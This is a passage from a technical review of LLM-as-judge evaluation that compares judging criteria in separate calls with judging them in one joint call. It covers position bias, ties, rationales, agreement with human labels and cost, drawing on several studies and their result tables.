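According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces length and position biases "by up to 50%", which for position bias means percentage points. The largest drop in the table below is on science and technology questions, where position bias falls from 59.3% to 10.3%, a drop of 49 points, or 83% of the original figure. The baseline is again the direct question, so part of each drop could come from asking for scores.

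| Questions | LLaMA-2-70B, direct | LLaMA-2-70B, separate criteria | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Roleplay | 29.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Extracting information | 70.7% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Science and technology | 59.3% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Humanities | 59.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Coding | 52.3% | 25.7% | 19.7% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 20.3% | 22.7% |
| Mathematics | 45.7% | 17.7% | 19.0% |

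For the last three subjects, the judges also saw a reference answer written by GPT-4. When LLaMA-2-70B judged each criterion separately, its preferences were about as stable as GPT-4's were when asked directly, except on extraction and coding.

Judging each criterion separately did little to make GPT-4's verdicts more stable. On the writing questions, the share of verdicts that changed went from 17.3% to 17.0%, a difference of one pair in 300. On pairs that included one of GPT-4's own responses, it rose slightly, from 6.3% to 7.3%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose by three points in both cases, so separate criteria may have improved some of its verdicts without making them more stable. Two weaker judges did become more stable, with the share of changed verdicts falling from 30.7% to 20.0% for Vicuna-33B and from 62.3% to 48.3% for LLaMA-2-7B.

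One explanation is that GPT-4 made fewer careless errors for the method to remove. Another is that its remaining errors affected all the criteria in the same way.

### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, also compared separate and joint judging, but looked at which answers won instead of how often verdicts flipped. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions. Some were correct, some contained factual errors and some imitated a learner's English. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

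When GPT-4 judged overall quality, it rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short answers with none (1206 versus 1096 Elo points). Wu and Aji therefore proposed separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the short correct answers scored higher than the long faulty ones (1158 versus 993).

They obtained these ratings from three separate queries per comparison, and also tried asking for all three verdicts in one query. The table shows some of the accuracy ratings.

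| Answer | Separate queries | One query |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1158 | 1146 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1120 | 1221 |
| Factually correct, a few language errors, long | 1139 | 1178 |
| Factually correct, many grammar errors, long | 1018 | 911 |

The Elo ratings imply that the long answer with a factual error would beat the short correct one on accuracy in 61% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged all the criteria in one query, and in 45% when it judged each separately. Wu and Aji suspect that the criteria influenced one another despite the prompt's instruction to judge them independently. Separate queries didn't remove the problem, since GPT-4 still rated a factually correct answer with bad grammar lower on accuracy than an answer with a factual error.

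GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, but the ratings combine the two orders, and Wu and Aji don't report how often its preference changed with the order for either kind of query. Their result supports judging criteria separately to keep one from influencing the judgment of another, but it doesn't show whether this reduces position bias.

### Which errors cancel

Simple arithmetic, which is not part of Saha and colleagues' paper, shows when adding up criteria helps. The earlier model of a flip, with a preference d and a position bias b, also works for scores on a single criterion if d and b are measured in points.

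*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same split to measure both preference and position bias. It codes each verdict from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If the verdict is +2 in one order and 0 after the responses are swapped, the preference for the response that originally came first is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, and the bias towards the first position is (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

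If k criteria have the same d and b, response A's total lead across them is k(d + b) when it comes first and k(d − b) when it comes second, so both the preference and the bias are multiplied by k. Suppose A deserves a lead of 0.4 points on every criterion and the first position adds 0.6. On one criterion, A leads by 1.0 when it comes first and trails by 0.2 when it comes second. Over five criteria, those totals become a lead of 5.0 and a deficit of 1.0, so the verdict still flips when the order changes.

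The result changes if the position effect varies from criterion to criterion. Suppose the effects are +0.6, −0.6, +0.6, −0.6 and +0.6. They add up to 0.6, while A's deserved lead adds up to 2.0. A then leads by 2.6 in one order and 1.4 in the other, so A wins in both orders.

Most judges probably fall between these cases. Let the position effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the effects on any two criteria for the same pair. The variance of their total is

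k × s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a deserved lead of 0.4 per criterion and s = 0.6, the expected flip rates are:

| Criteria | Correlation r | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit. This could explain GPT-4's result. In the fifteen-judge study of position bias, GPT-4 favored the first response in some pairs and the second in about as many others. Judging criteria separately can cancel this bias only if its direction also varies between criteria within the same pair. If GPT-4 formed a better general impression of whichever response came first in a pair, a halo effect would carry that error into every score. We can't tell whether this happened without the scores for each criterion.

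The winner on total score can also change with the order even when the winner on each criterion doesn't. Suppose the short Lisbon plan should lead by 1 point on accuracy and 1 on brevity and trail by 1.5 on completeness, but the judge adds 0.3 points on each criterion to whichever plan comes first. The short plan's leads are then 1.3, 1.3 and −1.2 when it comes first, and 0.7, 0.7 and −1.8 when it comes second. It wins accuracy and brevity in both orders, but its total lead changes from 1.4 to −0.4 because the correct leads mostly cancel when summed and the biases add up. Counting the criteria each plan wins, instead of adding points, would give the short plan a two-to-one win in both orders.

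### Shared bias in newer judges

Some recent judges' order bias favours the same position nearly every time. *BayesJudge* reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in which the summaries appeared. It chose whichever summary came later both times in 87% of them, and whichever came earlier both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the later summary (83% against 8%), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more mixed (48% against 27%). A judge with a bias as consistent as Claude Haiku 4.5's would probably show it on every criterion.

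When Cao and colleagues had judges compare responses on one attribute per call, the two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose the second response about 80% of the time, regardless of which response was second. Adding more attributes would not cancel this position bias.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) found that combining a judge's verdicts on many criteria widened the first program's lead over the second. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compared 3,785 pairs of programs on about 20 criteria each, apparently one at a time, though the paper also describes judging some of them together. The first program won 44.4% of the verdicts on individual criteria and the second won 31.5%, a gap of 12.9 points. When each pair was decided by which program won more criteria, the first won 56.4% of pairs and the second won 39.1%, a gap of 17.3 points. Humans preferred the first program in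 45.0% of pairs and the second in 43.4%.

The wider gap comes mostly from fewer ties, because the ratio of first-position wins to second-position wins hardly changed (1.41 and 1.44). But if the position effects had cancelled out, combining 20 criteria should have brought this ratio close to the human ratio of 1.04.

CriterAlign addresses order effects by judging each criterion with the two programs in both orders and discarding criteria whose verdict changes. After this filtering, the first program won the majority of criteria in 46.1% of pairs and the second in 47.0%. The paper reports that 34% of verdicts were discarded, but the drop in its totals from 75,177 to 55,511 implies 26%. At least one criterion was discarded in 93% of pairs.

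Filtering by criterion preserves more information than the tie rule in Branch-Solve-Merge, which can turn a whole pair into a tie because of one unstable score. Filtering can also change the winner. If the judge's verdict on completeness flips for the two Lisbon plans, the filter discards the long plan's best criterion, and the short plan wins on the remaining two. In CriterAlign, a final model call uses both programs and the surviving verdicts to pick the overall winner. Li and colleagues measure the accuracy of this final verdict but not how often it flips, so position bias could return there.

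Separate calls don't make individual verdicts steady either. Cao and colleagues' other 19 judges included large models from 2026, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across the 87 attributes, the median consistency between orders was 78%. It was 81% for completeness, 79% for factual accuracy, 73% for clarity and 69% for conciseness. Conciseness is harder to judge than length, since a short response that omits something useful isn't clearly more concise than a longer one.

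Cao and colleagues asked for overall verdicts in only one order, so their data can't show whether a total over the attributes would flip less often than a direct choice. Zarei and colleagues found that verdicts on individual criteria usually flipped more often than overall verdicts, but they used joint calls and did not add the verdicts up. Neither result contradicts the gains for LLaMA-2-70B, because a total can be steadier than its parts. For example, if the short Lisbon plan leads by two points on both accuracy and brevity, it has the higher total in both orders even if a half-point change flips the completeness verdict.

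## Does judging each criterion separately bring the judge closer to human judgments?

Branch-Solve-Merge raised LLaMA-2-70B's agreement with people, but some of that gain followed automatically from having fewer contradictory verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues ran a more direct test on the 2,205 response pairs of PRIMEAPE. They had judges assess the same criteria together in one call and in separate calls, then compared both sets of verdicts with human verdicts on each criterion. On average, separate calls did not increase the judges' agreement with people. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls reduced it.

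### Joint and separate calls, with and without rationales

The twelve judges ranged from small open models such as Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each compared every pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie. The researchers tested judging all the criteria in one call and judging each in a separate call, both with and without a rationale of one or two sentences per criterion. In joint calls with rationales, they prompted the judge to write all five rationales before giving any verdict. They kept the wording of the criteria the same throughout.

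The table shows changes in points. The reliable judges are the seven that gave a usable verdict at least 90% of the time under all four conditions.

| Change | Macro-F1, all judges | Macro-F1, reliable judges | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy, reliable judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint to separate calls, no rationales | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Joint to separate calls, with rationales | −3.0 | −2.3 | −4.9 | −4.0 |
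| Adding rationales to joint calls | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Adding rationales to separate calls | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −4.0 |

In joint calls without rationales, macro-F1 averaged 38 out of 100, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 49.4. With rationales, separate calls lowered macro-F1 for all twelve judges.

Rationales helped in joint calls mainly by making weak judges more likely to give a usable verdict. Three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini) often failed to give one, which counts as an error. With rationales, their share of usable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points and their macro-F1 by 7.0 points. The other nine judges must then have lost about half a point of macro-F1 on average.

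Unusable verdicts don't explain the loss from separate calls. When the researchers left them out, accuracy with rationales still fell by 5.4 points.

The choice of prompt may have favoured joint calls slightly. Mikhailov and colleagues tested three prompts in joint calls without rationales, used the results to pick one for each language, and adapted it to the other conditions. This could hide a small benefit of separate calls without rationales, but it can't easily explain the 3-point loss, because neither condition with rationales influenced the choice.

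### Ties and single-criterion rationales

The loss from adding rationales to separate calls fell on the criteria where people most often saw no difference:

| Criterion | Human ties | Change in macro-F1 from adding rationales to separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | −1.7 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | −4.6 |
| Relevance | 42.7% | −1.3 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | +0.1 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | +0.3 |

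A plausible reason is that a judge asked to explain its verdict on one criterion looks for a difference and picks a winner even if the difference is small. Suppose both Lisbon plans had correct opening times, but one gave them to the minute and the other rounded them. A judge writing only about accuracy might prefer the precise plan. In a joint call, the same judge could mention the precision under completeness and call accuracy a tie.

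Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell more than macro-F1, as we would expect if judges declared fewer ties, because ties make up about half of the human labels but only a third of the weight in macro-F1. Rationales also averaged 65 words per criterion in separate calls and 33 in joint calls, but a smaller share of the content in the separate-call rationales followed from what the human annotators had written (12.7% against 22.5%, as estimated by a language model). The extra text therefore consisted largely of points the annotators had not raised. Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that longer rationales don't consistently match human reasoning better, but they don't establish why agreement fell. Comparing how often each judge declared a tie under the four conditions would test the explanation directly.

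The judges already picked a winner too often. On 8.9% of verdicts, the five best judges agreed with one another but disagreed with the annotator. In 57% of those cases, they preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie.

The safety figures are weak evidence because people preferred one response on safety in only about 119 of the 2,205 pairs, and in only one of the 86 Spanish pairs. Macro-F1 averages the scores for three verdicts, and two of those scores depend on these few pairs.

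### Position bias by criterion and language

Mikhailov and colleagues measured position bias only in joint calls without rationales, so we can't tell from their data whether separate calls reduce it. They scored each verdict +1 if it favored the response shown first, −1 if it favored the second, and 0 for a tie. The mean over both orders was +0.14. Judges picked the first position in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders on 4.2%.

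The bias was strongest on relevance (+0.20) and weakest on naturalness (+0.06), although people declared ties about equally often on the two. The mean score was at least +0.20 in the Spanish, English and Norwegian sets and below +0.10 in the French, Hindi and Yoruba sets. The six sets other than English use the same translated requests, so the gap between Spanish and Hindi can't be due to the requests, but it might be due to differences in the quality of the responses.

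A judge could again score near zero and still change many of its verdicts when the responses were swapped. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen2.5-7B.

This bias complicates the comparison of joint and separate calls, which always showed the judges response A first. When people had a preference, they chose response A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety, so a judge that favours the first response would agree with them more often by chance. If separate calls reduced that bias, agreement could fall even as the judge improved. Running all four conditions in both orders would show whether this happened.

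### When the criteria favour different responses

People preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of pairs in PRIMEAPE, compared with 74% in Multi-Crit, the set of paired responses to requests with images. Letting one criterion influence another should therefore reduce a judge's agreement with people more in Multi-Crit, and judging each criterion in a separate call should help more there.

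Xiong and colleagues tested this with four commercial judges. The joint prompt listed all the criteria for a pair, usually three or four, and told the judge to analyse each independently. In both joint and separate calls, the judge wrote a justification for each criterion. The final human labels contain no ties, and both prompts asked for a winner. The table shows percent accuracy for joint calls, then separate calls. "Both correct" means the judge matched the human labels on two criteria for which people preferred different responses. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure.

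| Judge | Open-ended: accuracy | Open-ended: both correct | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 → 69.6 | 26.4 → 44.9 | 63.2 → 69.8 | 34.5 → 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.4 → 68.5 | 43.5 → 38.5 | 79.6 → 77.4 | 61.6 → 56.6 |
| o4-mini | 68.8 → 69.7 | 40.1 → 43.1 | 75.6 → 80.9 | 55.9 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 → 63.7 | 41.1 → 37.9 | 71.0 → 73.1 | 40.2 → 52.3 |

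Separate calls clearly helped GPT-4o. In joint calls on open-ended requests, it did barely better than chance when two criteria conflicted. GPT-5 did slightly better in joint calls on both kinds of task. o4-mini and Gemini did better with separate calls on reasoning problems, but on open-ended requests o4-mini improved only a little and Gemini did worse. The reasoning part has only 425 verdicts, so GPT-5's difference there is about nine verdicts.

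One of o4-mini's errors shows how a joint call can go wrong. A user asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, along with his hair colour and hairstyle. One answer gave "30s" but added period clothing that the image doesn't show. The other invented nothing but gave "late 30s to early 40s", which isn't a single ten-year bracket. In separate calls, o4-mini preferred the first answer on completeness and the second on factuality, as people did. In a joint call, it counted the age range against the second answer on factuality too, and overlooked the invented clothing in the first.

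Judges were more likely to name the same winner on every criterion when they judged all the criteria in one joint call. GPT-4o detected that different criteria favoured different responses in 66% of the conflicting open-ended pairs with separate calls and 39% with joint calls. The share was lower with joint calls in seven of the eight combinations of judge and task. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to the way models generate text, because each verdict depends on those already written.

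More uniform verdicts can still improve some scores. On open-ended requests, o4-mini got every criterion right on 36.8% of pairs in joint calls and 32.8% in separate calls, although its accuracy on single verdicts was slightly lower in joint calls. When a judge's errors are concentrated in fewer pairs, more pairs have no errors. The better method could therefore depend on whether someone needs every verdict on a pair to be correct or the most accurate verdict on a given criterion.

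### Scoring one text at a time

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the formats in pointwise scoring with three judges from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used 1,021 texts with human labels from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, medical conversations, essays and dialogues. The judges gave 5,003 verdicts, either one per call or all the verdicts for a text in one call, and explained each verdict in both formats. The researchers divided the texts into nine sets, which gives 27 comparisons across the three judges.

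Separate and joint calls were equally accurate to within 5 points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. Separate calls were clearly more accurate in two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies. Joint calls were clearly more accurate in the other two, by about 6 points for both Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English. After correction for the number of comparisons, the main test supports only the essay results.

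Those essay results seem to come largely from leniency. Both judges scored the essays too low, but less so in joint calls. Luna's average score was 1.28 levels below the human average in separate calls and 1.05 below it in joint calls. Its share of exact matches rose from 14% to 20%, compared with 51% between human raters. Exact matches rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

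Without the essays, separate calls were 0.5 points more accurate for Luna, 0.7 points more accurate for Gemini, and 1.2 points less accurate for DeepSeek. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of scoring a single text:

- Single rubric: one call with the experts' rubric returns one overall score.
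- Rewritten rubric: a model first revises the rubric to make it clearer and more structured.
- List of items: a separate call decides whether the text contains each required element, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial examples.
- Prompt optimisation: a program searches for the instructions that work best on artificial examples.

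Five models judged four sets of texts that experts had scored. The table compares the single rubric with the two methods that split up the judgment. Each figure is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage adjusted for the length of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Student essays: single → decomposed | Replies to harmful requests: single → decomposed | Biology answers: single → list | Agents ordering DNA: single → list |
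|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Decomposition increased the error for every judge on both sets. However, it changed the criteria as well as the method, since a model wrote the subcriteria and the weights came from artificial examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those examples too closely. The result is evidence against this whole procedure, but weaker evidence about judging the original criteria one at a time.

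Scoring with a list of items is more relevant to this question, because each item is judged in its own call. On the biology answers, whose lists had between one and 22 items, this method reduced the error of the three smaller models and increased that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many items at once. With only 48 answers, the differences could be due to chance. The study also didn't test a single call that returned a verdict on every item, so we can't tell how much of the change came from using separate calls and how much from scoring by items.

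### Why the results differ

Rationales alone can't explain why separate calls helped GPT-4o in Multi-Crit but hurt every judge in PRIMEAPE, because the judges wrote rationales in both tests. Ties are a more plausible explanation. A judge that looks hard for a difference is wrong when the correct verdict is a tie, and no correct verdict in Multi-Crit was a tie.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose people declare a tie on a share t of verdicts, and separate calls raise accuracy by g points where people have a preference and lower it by h points where they see a tie. The overall change is

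(1 − t) × g − t × h

With the invented values g = 5 and h = 15, accuracy rises by 5 points if there are no ties and falls by 5 points if half the labels are ties. It doesn't change if the share of ties is g/(g + h), or 25%. The same judge can therefore gain accuracy from separate calls on one dataset and lose it on another.

The criteria also differed in how often they conflicted. A judge that picks the same winner on every criterion must make at least one mistake on 74% of pairs in Multi-Crit, while conflicts force such a mistake on only 10% of pairs in PRIMEAPE. When one response is usually better on every criterion, letting one criterion influence another does little harm and may even correct a careless verdict. Pan and colleagues, who found that judging each criterion in a separate call helped, used specific requirements, and a response can easily meet only some of them.

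Stronger judges seem to benefit less from separate calls. In Multi-Crit, GPT-5 did better with joint calls, while the older GPT-4o did much worse. On the biology answers, only the smaller models gained from a list of items. But capability doesn't explain every result. The weak judges in PRIMEAPE gained nothing on average from separate calls, and o4-mini, the most accurate judge of reasoning in Multi-Crit, lost 5 points there with joint calls.

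Pointwise results don't apply directly to pairwise comparison, because a shift in scores common to all texts cancels when two of them are compared. The largest advantage of joint calls in Rao and Callison-Burch's study seems to come mostly from such a shift, so it is weak evidence about whether joint or separate calls are better for identifying the better response.

PRIMEAPE also raises a doubt about SARA, which trains a judge's joint analyses to resemble its separate ones. With rationales, PRIMEAPE's separate verdicts were further from human judgments than its joint verdicts. This finding may not apply to SARA, however, because SARA's judges scored one response at a time.

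### What separate calls cost

For one pair of responses and five criteria, the number of calls is:

| Method | One order of responses | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, joint call | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise, joint call repeated with three orders of criteria | 3 | 6 |
| Pairwise, separate calls | 5 | 10 |
| Pointwise, joint call for each response | 2 | not needed |
| Pointwise, separate calls for each response | 10 | not needed |

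With five criteria, judging them jointly takes fewer calls than judging them separately in both response orders, even if the joint calls vary the order of both the responses and the criteria. Judging all 2,205 pairs in PRIMEAPE in both response orders would take 4,410 joint calls or 22,050 separate ones per judge.

Mikhailov and colleagues made 15 calls per pair with each judge, ten of them for the two conditions that used separate calls. Across the twelve judges, they made 396,900 calls, at an estimated cost of at least $660.

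The bill rises more slowly than the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's separate format needed 4.9 times as many calls as the joint format, but cost at most 1.8 times as much:

| Judge | Joint calls (1,021) | Separate calls (5,003) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.2 |

Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its hidden reasoning, and it has to write about each criterion whether it judges them separately or together. Providers also charge less for opening text that many requests share. Without that discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.4 times as much as its joint calls. The ratio grows with the number of criteria. On dialogues with ten criteria, Gemini's separate calls cost 2.5 times as much as its joint calls. DeepSeek's ratio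 is less certain because different companies ran the model in the two formats.

In these separate calls, the criterion came before the text, so the provider could reuse only the general instructions and charged for the text again each time. Putting the text first and the criterion last might make separate calls cheaper, especially for pairs of long responses, but it would also change what the judge reads first.

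Joint calls carry a small risk because one failed reply can lose all the verdicts on a text. DeepSeek's five failed joint calls lost 24 verdicts, whereas nine failed separate calls lost only nine.

Either format costs far less than human graders. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants score student essays, and three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology in college, score biology answers. GPT-4.1 with the single rubric was about 3 percentage points closer to the experts than the assistants were on the essays, and the difference on the biology answers was not significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the assistants. The list of items would multiply the calls by up to 22 for the longest biology answers, which is small next to that difference in cost.
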